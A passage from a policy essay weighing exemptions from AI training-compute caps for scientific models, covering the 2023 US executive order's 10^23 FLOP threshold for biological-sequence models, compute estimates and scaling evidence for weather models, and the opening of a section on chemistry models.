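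Their advice needs some adapting, though. Science is not among the common exemptions they list, which include small businesses, open-source developers and providers of social services. The closest is for startups in fields with unusually large potential benefits. They also had California's rules on frontier models in mind, where a mistaken exemption means the state loses some information. In one of their examples, a model is exempted after months of use without adding materially to a particular risk. Under a cap, the developer needs the exemption before training the model, so it cannot have such a record. The best available substitute is probably evidence from smaller models of the same design, trained on the same kind of data.

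Weil and colleagues also set out the choices in designing an exemption process. The developer may certify itself, or an outside party or a regulator may decide. The exemption may require evidence or rest on a presumption, follow a formula or a weighing of factors, take effect automatically or after review, and last for a fixed period or indefinitely. For a reporting threshold, self-certification may be good enough. Mistakes are more serious under a cap, so there is a strong case for requiring a regulator to review evidence first and grant only exemptions that expire.

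### Arguments against

Yudkowsky objects to exemptions because they add complexity. He wants China to see that the United States is not seeking an advantage, and every exemption gives a suspicious government something to question, such as whether the other side's enormous "biology" run is really biology. Keep the Future Human similarly recommends definitions as crisp as possible for anything governments prohibit outright. A limit with no exceptions, even for curing cancer, is also easier to explain to the public.

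This is a good reason to keep exemptions few and closely defined, but a weaker reason to have none, because a compute cap is already complicated. Governments have to agree on which operations to count and how to treat further training of old models, and their inspectors have to look at code and data in any case. A short list of exempt fields, each with its own upper limit, adds more work of the same kind. The objection is strongest where an exemption would bring little benefit, since even a little extra suspicion would outweigh it.

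Lobbying is harder to deal with. Finke studies the conditions under which governments might relax a compute limit, and expects companies with money at stake to put great effort into meeting any such condition, whatever its purpose. An exemption relaxes the limit for one class of models, so companies should respond in the same way, by relabelling products as scientific. Each field that won an exemption would also encourage the next to apply. Abolishing exemptions would not end the lobbying, however, because companies would turn to the cap itself. Exemptions may even divide the opposition, since weather agencies and materials laboratories that are already exempt have less reason to join a campaign against the cap. Exemptions do change whom companies lobby. A director-general who can exempt anything "deemed safe" is an easier target than a fixed list that only the member governments can amend.

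The broadest objection is that exempting any body defeats the purpose of a cap. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper by Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposes an international consortium called MAGIC that would enforce a global cap and be exempt from it. Critics reply that if nobody knows how to build a general system safely, the consortium should not build one either. They add that if training above the cap is safe enough for the consortium, other countries will want to do it too. Miotti's draft treaty leaves out the exempt consortium.

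The objection to exempting whole organizations seems right, and it applies to scientific organizations too. A national weather service with a blanket exemption could train a chatbot, and its good intentions would not make the chatbot safer. An exemption for weather models depends instead on what the developer trains, so it does not permit anyone to build a general system. The objection applies to this exemption only if inspectors cannot tell a weather model from a chatbot before training starts, or if the weather model can later become something more general.

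## A stricter line: the 10^23 threshold for biological-sequence models

The 2023 US executive order is the clearest example of a stricter compute threshold for one scientific field. It lasted less than fifteen months and covered very few models. Drafters can still learn from it, because any similar rule would also depend on the assumption that biological models become more dangerous as developers use more compute to train them.

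### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(b)(i) of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set the threshold. It applied reporting duties to any model trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", and to any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations. Because the order counted both integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) and floating-point operations, a developer could not avoid the reporting duties by switching to another number format.

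Companies had to tell the government what they were training or planning to train, who held the model's parameters, and how they protected the training process and the parameters against theft and tampering. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any red-teaming they had already done on biological weapons, hacking and a few other dangers.

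These duties were light, since a developer that filed its reports could train and publish a biological model of any size. Halstead notes in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that no US regulation required developers of such tools to assess the tools' risks or withhold any that seemed too dangerous.

The wording also left some doubt about who had to report. The duties for models applied to "companies", while a separate duty to declare large computing clusters also applied to individuals and "other organizations or entities". On a literal reading, a university that trained a protein model with 10^23 FLOP might not have had to report it. That would be a strange gap, because academic groups build many of the best tools in this field. Halstead assumes that the rule covered anyone developing such a model.

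Section 4.2 does not explain why the biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, but the rest of the order makes the motive fairly clear. It commissioned two studies of how AI might add to biological risks and set conditions on where federally funded researchers could buy made-to-order DNA. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the White House considered biological risk a major concern for AI safety.

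The size of biological models probably explains the 10^23 threshold. In 2023 the largest one known had used about as much compute as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The general threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which was just above the compute used for the largest chatbots of the time, would have covered no existing biological model. The 10^23 threshold was similarly close to the largest biological model, but just below it.

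### From interim rule to revocation

Both thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined which models companies had to report. The order required the Secretary to issue that definition and update it regularly.

The job went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls. In January 2024 it sent a compulsory survey to companies it believed were building or planning large dual-use models. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report quarterly on their current training runs and those planned for the next six months.

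The proposed rule kept the general threshold of 10^26 operations but left out the lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Bureau wrote that these models "will be addressed in a separate survey", so it had neither abandoned the lower threshold nor made it permanent. A separate survey had practical advantages. The Bureau expected its rule to affect only a small number of organisations and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, and some of its questions for chatbot companies would not have suited a protein laboratory.

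Encode, an advocacy group, supported a separate biological threshold in its comments on the proposal but wanted the Bureau to define it better. The Bureau had little time to do so. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, with *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He confirmed the revocation to Congress that March in *House Document 119-28* (2025).

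### Which models were above the line

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined nearly a hundred models in January 2024. Only one clearly exceeded the threshold. This was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, where a token is usually a single amino acid, one of the building blocks of a protein. The shortcut rule gives:

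6 × (100 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

This estimate is well above the 10^23 threshold, and it could be too low. The developers used 768 A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023, which could have performed about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP at peak speed. The estimate therefore implies a utilisation of only 18%, compared with the usual 30–50% for large runs.

However, the developers were Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, both in China. The Bureau was collecting information from US companies under a law about American industry, so it had no obvious way to demand a report from either developer. The biological threshold may therefore not have applied to any finished American model in its first months.

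Halstead later counted three models above the threshold: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica. ESM3 is a protein model from the American company EvolutionaryScale. Galactica is Meta's language model for science, and Epoch AI thinks it probably fell outside the rule because biological data made up less than half of its training data.

Larger models have appeared since. ESM3's developers put its training compute at about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The Arc Institute, a research non-profit, released the genome model Evo 2 with its partners in February 2025. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the shortcut rule, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

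| Model | What it learns from | Training compute | Compared with 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold (2021) | Protein sequences and structures | At most 3.7 × 10^20 | About 270 times lower |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | Protein sequences | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times higher |
| ESM3 (2024) | Protein sequences, structures and functions | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 times higher |
| Evo 2 (2025) | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times higher |

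Training compute for biological models has grown more slowly than the early data suggested. Epoch AI estimated that it had risen 8- to 10-fold a year over the previous six years. At that pace from mid-2023, the largest model would have used about 4–6 × 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Evo 2 used less than four times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B, which is growth of a little over twofold a year. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI fitted its trend to many models, not just the record holders. A company could also have trained something larger in secret, though Epoch AI knew of no biology model above 10^25 FLOP at that point.

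Heim and Koessler worry that a low threshold would catch too many developers. The 10^23 FLOP threshold caught almost nobody at first, but more than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of it in January 2024, so even modest growth would push many of their successors over it. Officials who wanted to keep the threshold near the top of the field, where it was in 2023, would have to raise it to around 10^24 FLOP.

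ESM3 and Evo 2 each used more than 10^24 FLOP, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have prohibited their training unless its technical body had granted an exemption. Policymakers who set a cap at that level would therefore have to decide at the outset whether to exempt biology models.

### Does more compute make biological models better?

The best way to test the effect of compute is to train one design at several sizes on the same data. Meta trained its protein model ESM2 this way in six versions, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. Each version had to predict hidden amino acids in a protein. Researchers score this task by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options left for each hidden amino acid. Random guessing among the 20 common amino acids would score 20. The smallest version scored 10.45 and the largest 6.37. The larger versions also predicted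 protein structure better.

Larger models are not always better at other tasks. On ProteinGym, a benchmark that compares models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, the ESM2 version with 650 million parameters does about as well as the one with 15 billion. The additional compute made the model better at guessing amino acids but not at predicting what a mutation would do, which is closer to what a protein designer needs.

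Epoch AI is more positive about scale. It says protein language models have benefited greatly from more parameters and compute, and notes that xTrimoPGLM-100B beats the 15-billion-parameter ESM2 on most benchmark tasks. But xTrimoPGLM-100B also has a different design and was trained on over a billion extra sequences from soil, seawater and other environments, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better data. Heim and Koessler's complaint that biology has few scaling studies still seems fair, particularly for models that design proteins or genomes.

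The choice of training data can affect a model's risk more than the amount of compute used to train it. The developers of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, in the hope of making misuse harder. The developers of Evo 2 did the same, and reported that their model performs poorly on those viruses. A rule based on compute would still rank Evo 2 among the most dangerous biological models because it is one of the largest ever trained, even though it is weak in the area that most concerns biosecurity experts.

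This protection is easy to undo. *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, mainly at Johns Hopkins and Stanford, reports that within weeks of Evo's developers publishing its parameters, other scientists had trained it further on data about viruses that infect humans. The scientists chose a harmless family of viruses. Three of the article's authors had worked on Evo, and they used the example to show that adding the missing data is often much cheaper than training a large model from scratch, not to attack the model or its makers. The extra training adds so little to the total compute that a threshold would hardly register it.

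### Does a better biological model mean more danger?

Some biological tools predict how a protein folds, some suggest new proteins, and others control laboratory equipment. Halstead argues that because these tools are varied, compute will be a less reliable guide to their danger than it is for chatbots. A large model that predicts protein shapes may well be safer than a small one that predicts which changes would make a virus more harmful.

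*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published evidence and concluded that neither the biological tools nor the language models of the time posed an immediate risk. Even with a very capable model, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill to make and test whatever the software suggested. The paper also describes the tools' limits. In drug research, structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, one of the most celebrated tools, often work less well than structures measured in a laboratory. The model learns patterns and does not account for conditions such as temperature or acidity.

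This finding is about 2024, and Peppin and colleagues stress that the evidence was thin. Few studies had tested biological tools for misuse, so a lack of demonstrated risk is weak evidence of safety. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues are more worried in their 2026 report, where they say that AI-enabled design, cheaper DNA and laboratory automation are together making dangerous capabilities available to more people. Cheaper DNA and laboratory automation don't depend on the size of a training run. If they are right, the same model will become more dangerous as laboratory work gets easier, even though its training compute stays the same.

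The most direct way to test the 10^23 threshold would be to rank existing tools by risk and count how many of the riskiest exceed it. The order asked the Department of Homeland Security to identify the types of model that might present such risks. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) mentions an existing classification that sorts tools by capability and maturity but does not identify which ones are of particular concern.

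Halstead proposes that governments do this work regularly from published papers. Officials would list the capabilities that worry them, estimate how much risk each one adds, and check which released tools appear to have them. They would run no experiments, so they would create no new dangerous knowledge. But they would have to keep the results confidential, because attackers could use a public list to find the most dangerous tools. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether a compute threshold covered the right models.

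### Small tools and scattered developers

Moulange and colleagues think compute controls are poorly suited to most biological design tools, because these tools need little compute. Their example is RoseTTAFold, a popular program for predicting protein structures. It has 130 million parameters, and its developers trained it for four weeks on eight chips. The training took at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP and would have cost about $10,000 in 2023. At the 2026 prices used earlier, it would cost less than $1,000.

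They do not claim that RoseTTAFold is especially dangerous, but it shows that a small tool can be among the best at its task, so a dangerous tool could be small too. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP misses models of that size. To cover them, the government would have to lower the threshold to about 10^20 FLOP, which almost any laboratory with a few good chips can reach. Heim and Koessler's objection would then fully apply, so no single threshold can both cover the small tools and be workable.

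Whether developers are concentrated in a few countries depends on which models the rule covers. Moulange and colleagues describe a field spread across academic laboratories and start-ups in many countries, where compliance is hard to track and work can easily move abroad. Bloomfield and colleagues checked where authors worked for 59 publications on biological models. Of these publications, 58% had at least one author in the United States, and 83% had at least one in the United States, Britain, China or Germany. Of the 20 models with the most training compute, 18 had an author in the United States. So the United States alone could oversee most of the largest models, at least as of 2024, but would have much more trouble with the small ones.

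The order's reporting duties also suited chatbots better than biological tools. Companies had to describe how they protected a model's parameters from theft. This requirement makes sense for OpenAI, which keeps its main models' parameters secret, but the developers of most biological models publish theirs for anyone to download, so they would often have had nothing to protect.

Red-teaming raises a more serious problem. Testers usually ask a chatbot for dangerous information that experts already have, and see whether it helps. Halstead points out that a biological tool might instead give them a new dangerous design, and checking that design would carry the laboratory risks described earlier. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as testing whether an AI-controlled laboratory can make a harmless microbe without human help. Such tests are much safer, but officials would have to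 judge how well success with a harmless microbe predicts success with a harmful one.

These criticisms are strongest against a government that relies on the compute threshold alone. The 10^23 line was a reasonable, low-burden way to learn who was training the largest biological models. It did not delay or prohibit anything, and general models of biological sequences, which users can adapt to many tasks, do tend to need the most compute. But being above or below the line did not establish whether a developer was dangerous. To protect against misuse, governments need other measures. Moulange and colleagues list 25 and consider seven especially promising, including checks on who is using a tool, tests for dangerous capabilities, and screening by companies that make DNA to order.

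### Rules based on sensitive data

Bloomfield and colleagues would keep a trigger based on compute but add a second based on data. Under their proposal, a US agency would evaluate two kinds of model before release and could impose safety measures if necessary. The first kind is trained with a very large amount of compute, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large quantities of biological data. The second is trained with less compute but on especially sensitive data that are not widely available, such as new laboratory data on the traits that could let a virus cause a pandemic.

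For models trained mainly on biological sequences, this would raise the pure compute threshold a thousandfold compared with the order. Evo 2 would be about 45 times below it, so at present nearly all evaluations would be triggered by a model's training data. A small model trained on dangerous data would need an evaluation and a much larger one trained on plant enzymes would not, which seems to match the risk better. Few laboratories have such dangerous data, so the agency would also have fewer models to examine than under a low compute threshold.

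The rule would apply to both private companies and federally funded laboratories. Officials would presume openness and restrict a model only if the results justified it. But the authors do not say how much compute the data trigger would require. If the minimum were zero, a graduate student who fitted a simple statistical model to sensitive data might need federal approval to publish it. A high minimum would exempt the small, specialised tools that worry Moulange and colleagues. A minimum of perhaps 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP might work, since it would exclude ordinary statistics but cover a tool like RoseTTAFold.

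Restrictions on data also come too late for anything already public. According to Epoch AI, the main protein databases together hold around 7 billion sequences. One of the best annotated, UniProtKB, has 252 million entries, of which about 2% come from viruses. Most of these viruses are no threat to anyone. Researchers around the world have copies of the whole database, and no government could recall those copies.

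Controls could still work for data that nobody has produced yet. Bloomfield and colleagues think that AI models may struggle with the most worrying tasks without good measurements of how pathogens behave, and that no laboratory can yet produce such measurements automatically and at scale. They expect this to change as automated laboratories generate more data at lower cost. If they are right, governments have limited time to set rules before the data most useful to an attacker exist in quantity. They also caution that some models can already design things unlike anything in their training data, so withholding data would reduce the danger without removing it.

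The US National Institutes of Health already controls the distribution of some human genomic data, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that officials could draw on its policies when restricting access to biological data. The simplest extension would be a graded system in which most biological data stayed open. Researchers would have to identify themselves and state a purpose to obtain more sensitive data. They could use the most sensitive data only inside a secure facility, where they could train a model but not copy the data.

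A graded system would also create problems. Someone would have to decide which data belong in the restricted levels, and those decisions would reveal what experts consider dangerous. Scientists developing vaccines often need the same data as an attacker, so restrictions would slow some defensive work. Databases are also international. American, European and Japanese institutions jointly run the main collection of DNA sequences, and a laboratory could deposit its results in a country with looser rules.

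A model trained on restricted data retains some of what it learned, so a laboratory that publishes the model's parameters releases part of what the secure facility was protecting. Access rules for the data would therefore have to cover models trained on them. This would be a considerable change in biology, where scientists normally expect to publish their models along with their results.

Drafters can use both compute and data triggers. A notification threshold of around 10^24 FLOP would let officials know who is building the largest biological models, with little burden on anyone. A data trigger, with a much lower compute minimum, could determine which models need an evaluation before release. The same trigger could limit an exemption from a compute cap. A model like Evo 2 could be exempt from a 10^24 FLOP cap, but if it had been trained on restricted data about dangerous viruses, it would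 have to pass the evaluation before its developer could publish it.

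## A looser line: weather and climate models

Weather models are the usual candidates for a higher compute limit or an exemption, because better forecasts help almost everyone and few people could use them to do harm. Whether these models need either depends on how much compute they use, which their developers rarely report in FLOP, and on whether more compute would still improve them.

### How a learned forecast works

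Developers train these models mainly on reanalysis data, which are reconstructions of past weather. A weather centre fills the gaps in old measurements from stations, satellites and other sources with a physics-based model, which produces an hourly estimate of the whole atmosphere over several decades. The most widely used reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation whose forecasts are also the usual benchmark for these models.

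Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, divides the globe into about a million grid points, roughly 28 kilometres apart at the equator (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). Each point has 227 values, such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights. The model uses the present values and those from six hours earlier to predict the values six hours ahead. During training, software compares each prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. To forecast ten days ahead, the model makes 40 six-hour predictions in a row, treating each one as the new present.

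A physics-based model instead solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move. Lam and colleagues note that such models get more accurate with more compute but do not directly improve with a larger archive of past weather. They also need a supercomputer for every forecast. ECMWF's main ten-day forecast takes about 30 minutes on 128 computing nodes, according to *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026). GraphCast needs less than a minute on one chip, though on a coarser grid. Most of its compute goes into training, so a limit on training compute affects learned models but not purely physics-based ones, and hybrids are harder to classify.

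Most learned models still depend on physics for their starting point, which is an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF, for example, produces its estimate by combining new observations with a short physics-based forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system that skips this stage and predicts the weather directly from observations.

### How good the forecasts are

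In tests on the weather of 2018, GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast length. Most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere. GraphCast also predicted the paths of tropical cyclones more accurately from 18 hours to almost five days ahead. Lam and colleagues left rain out of the comparison because ERA5's rainfall data have known errors. They also found that GraphCast's maps become blurred at longer range, because blurring lowers the average error when the details are uncertain. They therefore repeated the comparison after blurring both forecasts by the amount that most reduced each one's error, and GraphCast was still more accurate on 88% of the combinations.

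Newer models make many slightly different forecasts, called an ensemble, to show how likely each outcome is. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) presents Google's latest model, which makes 64 forecasts at a time and starts a new set every hour. At short range, its temperature errors at weather stations it had not trained on were up to 40% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For rain, the improvement varied with the data used to check the forecasts, with errors up to 60% lower against a satellite product, 30% against American radar and 10% against rain gauges. The satellite product was also part of the training data, so the smaller gains are more convincing.

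Rasp and colleagues also compared WeatherNext 3 with AIFS, ECMWF's learned ensemble. WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better on upper-air variables in the first week of the forecast. The test covered only six weeks in the summer of 2026, and Google was testing its own model.

The evidence is weakest for extreme weather. Google's rainfall tests stop at 4 millimetres in six hours because heavier rain is too rare to score reliably, but flood forecasters care mostly about heavier rain. WeatherNext 3's ensemble also tends to predict too narrow a range of cyclone strengths, so it gives too little weight to unusually strong or weak storms. Record-breaking events are especially difficult for a model that learns from an archive containing nothing as severe, whereas the equations of physics still apply. *Beyond the record* (2026) compares four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on such events,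 two to ten days ahead, and warns that differences in training history make the rankings hard to interpret. Google tells users to rely on official warnings to protect life and property.

### Estimating the training compute

GraphCast is the easiest model to estimate because its code is public. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, measured 2.97 × 10^13 FLOP for one six-hour prediction. The main stage of training had 300,000 rounds of 32 examples, and computing the corrections roughly triples the cost:

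(2.97 × 10^13) × 32 × 300,000 × 3 ≈ 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP

Fine-tuning on longer forecasts added about 2.2 × 10^20, for a total of about 10^21 FLOP.

The shortcut rule fails for GraphCast because the model reuses its 36.7 million parameters across the whole globe. Counting each snapshot of the atmosphere as one token would give an estimate of 2 × 10^15 FLOP, which is about 400,000 times too low.

Estimates based on hardware can instead be too high. GraphCast trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips, which Subramanian and colleagues consider comparable to the A100. An A100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so this method gives nearly 10^22 FLOP, nine times the operation count. The chips must have spent most of their time moving data. Subramanian and colleagues' own model, which has a more conventional design, did reach 40% utilisation.

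The table's figures for the other models are based on an assumed utilisation of 40%, so they are probably too high, perhaps by up to nine times for designs like GraphCast's. *U-Cast* (2026) collects the training times for GenCast, Google DeepMind's first ensemble model, and for a coarse version of AIFS. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) converts Google's chips into A100 equivalents. Microsoft trained Aurora on 32 A100 chips for about two and a half weeks.

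| Model | Reported training | Compute, in FLOP | Caps it would exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA (2026) | 18.7 days of one H200 chip | 5 × 10^20 | None |
| GraphCast (2022) | Operations counted directly | 1 × 10^21 | None |
| GenCast | 160 TPU v5 chip-days | 5 × 10^21 | None |
| Aurora | 560 A100 chip-days | 6 × 10^21 | None |
| AIFS, coarse version | 256 H100 chip-days | 9 × 10^21 | None, but close to 10^22 |
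| WeatherNext 2 | 490 TPU chip-days | 1.6 × 10^22 | 10^22 |
| FourCastNet 3 | About 3,400 H100 and 320 A100 chip-days | 1.2 × 10^23 | 10^22, and possibly 10^23 |
| WeatherNext 3 (2026) | 13.7 TPU chip-years | 2.8 × 10^23 | 10^22, and probably 10^23 |

The WeatherNext 3 estimate is the least certain. About two-thirds of the model's chip time was on a new chip, the TPU7x, and the estimate is based on an assumed peak speed of 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second for this chip. If utilisation was as low as GraphCast's, the total would be only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

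None of these models reaches 10^24 FLOP, and all are hundreds of times below 10^26, though a cap of 10^22 would prohibit the newest ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not ban them, but the last three fall in its supervised range, where inspectors must approve each run.

The count also depends on how a rule defines a single model. WeatherNext 3 consists of two networks that Google trained separately and runs together, and WeatherNext 2 has four. A developer could argue that each network is a separate model, which would halve or quarter the count. A rule should therefore add up the compute of networks that a developer trains to work as one system.

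### Speed records on supercomputers

Public laboratories have reported far larger numbers, but these measure computing speed. *AERIS* (2025), from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, reports a sustained 10.21 exaFLOPS, or about 10^19 operations per second, on 10,080 nodes of a supercomputer. *ORBIT-2* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 1.8 exaFLOPS on 32,768 chips for a model that adds local detail to coarse climate data.

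At 10^19 operations per second, a run would pass the various limits quickly:

- 10^22 FLOP after 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes
- 10^23 FLOP after 10,000 seconds, or just under 3 hours
- 10^24 FLOP after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours
- 10^26 FLOP after 10 million seconds, or about 116 days

The speeds measured for AERIS and ORBIT-2 don't establish that either model took 10^24 FLOP to train. Engineers can measure a machine's speed in minutes, often with a larger model or more chips than they use for the final training. Without the length of the actual run, readers can't calculate total training compute from speed, so neither model belongs in the table.

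These speeds still matter when drafting a rule. A one-hour test at 10^19 operations per second uses 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so a laboratory could cross a 10^22 threshold while testing its software, without producing a useful model. The rule has to specify whether such tests count. A public laboratory could also cross a 10^24 cap in little more than a day, so inspectors would need to approve the run in advance because monthly reports would arrive too late.

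### Whether more compute still helps

Subramanian and colleagues tested this by training one model design at many sizes on ERA5. The error fell steadily and predictably as training compute rose from 6 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^19 FLOP. They then used this trend to plan two larger runs, at 3 × 10^20 and 2.25 × 10^21 FLOP, but both did worse than predicted.

The likely reason is a shortage of weather data. ERA5 provided about 330,000 hourly snapshots for training, and the largest run went through all of them about 14 times. By then the model was partly memorising the archive, as it did noticeably better on the training years than on a year held out of training. The usual remedies for memorisation narrowed that gap but did not bring the error down to the predicted level.

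Their formula for the best amount of data shows how severe the shortage could become. The number of snapshots should grow with compute to the power of 0.431. A run at 10^24 FLOP has 444 times the compute of their largest one, so it should see about 14 times as many snapshots:

444^0.431 ≈ 14, and 14 × 14 passes ≈ 190 passes through the archive

This goes well beyond the range they tested, so it should not be taken literally. But 14 passes already gave disappointing gains, so 190 passes through the same data would probably waste most of the compute.

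Better methods have also greatly reduced the compute needed. One of Subramanian and colleagues' models matched GraphCast with less than a tenth of its training compute. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution with two-sided transport attention* (2026) describes ASTRA, which had a lower error than GenCast on 73.5% of 600 comparisons with about a tenth of the compute. If these results are typical, forecasts could keep improving for some time under a fixed compute cap.

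Some evidence points the other way. Subramanian and colleagues trained their models to make a single best prediction, and ensemble models may scale differently. They also used only one archive at one resolution. WeatherNext 3 is larger than WeatherNext 2, works on a finer grid, and learns from satellite images, rainfall estimates and weather stations as well as reanalysis data. Its upper-air errors are about 5% lower, which extends useful forecasts by about six hours. Traditional forecasting gained about a day per decade, so six hours in little more than a year is fast progress. Google changed the size, the grid and the data together, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from compute. But finer grids and additional kinds of data give a larger model more to learn, and processing them takes compute.

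A general cap of 10^24 FLOP does not yet require an exemption for weather models, but it could within a few years. From GraphCast to WeatherNext 3, the compute used to train Google's leading weather models grew about 30-fold on the low estimate and 280-fold on the high one, in less than four years. If that growth continued, a successor would reach 10^24 FLOP in one to four years. A drafter could set a date to review the cap, or could give weather models a separate limit of 10^25 FLOP now, which is at least 35 times what WeatherNext 3 used. A general cap of 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP would need an exemption from the start, while a cap of 10^26 would make one unnecessary.

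A higher limit for weather models seems better than a full exemption. Today's archives contain too little data to give an honest forecaster much reason to train with 10^26 FLOP. If a company claimed to need that much for a weather model, inspectors should ask what else it was training on.

### Why weather models are the safest candidates

GraphCast was not trained on text and predicts only weather variables such as wind and temperature. Making it larger would at best make those predictions more accurate. The European Commission's decision to leave narrow weather models outside the general-purpose class therefore seems sound.

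The public benefit is also unusually easy to see. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) claims that its model can give an extra day of warning, and the company has released the model for anyone to use. Meteorological Technology International's *Nvidia launches open Earth-2 model family for AI weather forecasting* reports that weather agencies can run and adapt Nvidia's open models on their own computers. This should help countries that cannot afford a supercomputer for physics-based forecasting. However, these benefits come from existing models, so they do not show what a cap would prevent.

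### Military value

Weather forecasts have long been useful in war. Allied commanders postponed the Normandy landings by a day in June 1944 because of a forecast. Today, armed forces use forecasts to fly drones, move ships and know when clouds will block a satellite's view. A government might therefore suspect that a rival wants the weather exemption for military use.

This seems a weak reason to refuse, because a better wind forecast does not make loss of control over AI more likely. The advantage would also be small, since armed forces can already use physics-based forecasts, which the cap does not touch, and several good learned models are free to download. If treaty parties were still worried, they could require developers to publish the forecasts from any exempt model, which would remove most of the advantage and increase the public benefit. Armed forces would probably resist that condition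 for models that use secret observations, and those models could stay under the general cap.

### Language interfaces

WeatherNext 3 supplies forecasts to Google's Gemini chatbot, Search and Maps, according to Engadget's *Google's new AI weather model uses live satellite data for higher-resolution forecasts*. If someone can ask for a forecast and get it in English, the weather model may no longer be narrow.

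A weather model is still exempt when a chatbot uses it, provided the two models remain separate. The chatbot can request a forecast and put it into words, as it might look up a train timetable, and the weather model is not trained on the exchange. The general cap still applies to the chatbot. The exemption should not cover a single model trained on both weather and text so that it can explain its forecasts or take instructions, since that model would no longer be narrow.

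### Merger into wider Earth-science models

Weather models already cover neighbouring subjects. Aurora's training data include air pollution and the state of the sea. *ORBIT* (2024), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes a design with up to 113 billion parameters as a foundation for predicting the whole Earth system, from next week's weather to long-term climate. The shortage of data gives developers another reason to broaden what they train on. Subramanian and colleagues suggest using varied data from across the Earth sciences and beyond, so that models train on the same archive fewer times.

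Most of this is harmless. A model that predicts waves and smog as well as rain covers more physics, but it is no closer to being able to plan or write. An exemption that allowed only "weather" would draw developers into pointless disputes about whether an ocean current counts as weather. A more sensible exemption would cover models that predict physical conditions in the air, oceans, ice and land surface.

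The phrase "and beyond" is more worrying. Training on detailed images of the ground could teach a model to recognise vehicles and buildings, which would make it useful for surveillance. Training on scientific papers would teach it language. Officials could not rely on the model's design to detect such changes, because Subramanian and colleagues deliberately used a general-purpose design first developed for ordinary images. Inspectors would have to examine a large Earth model's training data and outputs to tell whether it is still a forecasting tool.

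## Chemistry and materials models: the case against a general exemption for science

An exemption is harder to justify for chemistry models than for weather models. Some chemistry models can propose poisons as easily as medicines, and they can be small enough to run on an old desktop computer. An exemption for all scientific models would also cover these, so a drafter needs to know whether a compute threshold applied to them to begin with.

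### Predictors, force fields and generators

The simplest chemistry models are property predictors. A chemist enters the structure of a molecule, and the model estimates how well the molecule dissolves, how readily it evaporates or how poisonous it is. A drug company can then discard most of its candidates before making any. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, had 15 experts study AI during 2025. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites a toxicity model with 87% balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on toxic and on harmless chemicals) across nine kinds of test. The animal tests themselves gave the same result only 81% of the time when repeated.

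Learned force fields calculate the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. Chemists usually do this with density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the quantum behaviour of electrons. The computation DFT requires grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms takes eight times as much computation, compared with twice as much for a learned force field. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of force fields from Meta, trained on about half a billion structures from DFT calculations. These models can finish calculations in less than a second that take hours with DFT.

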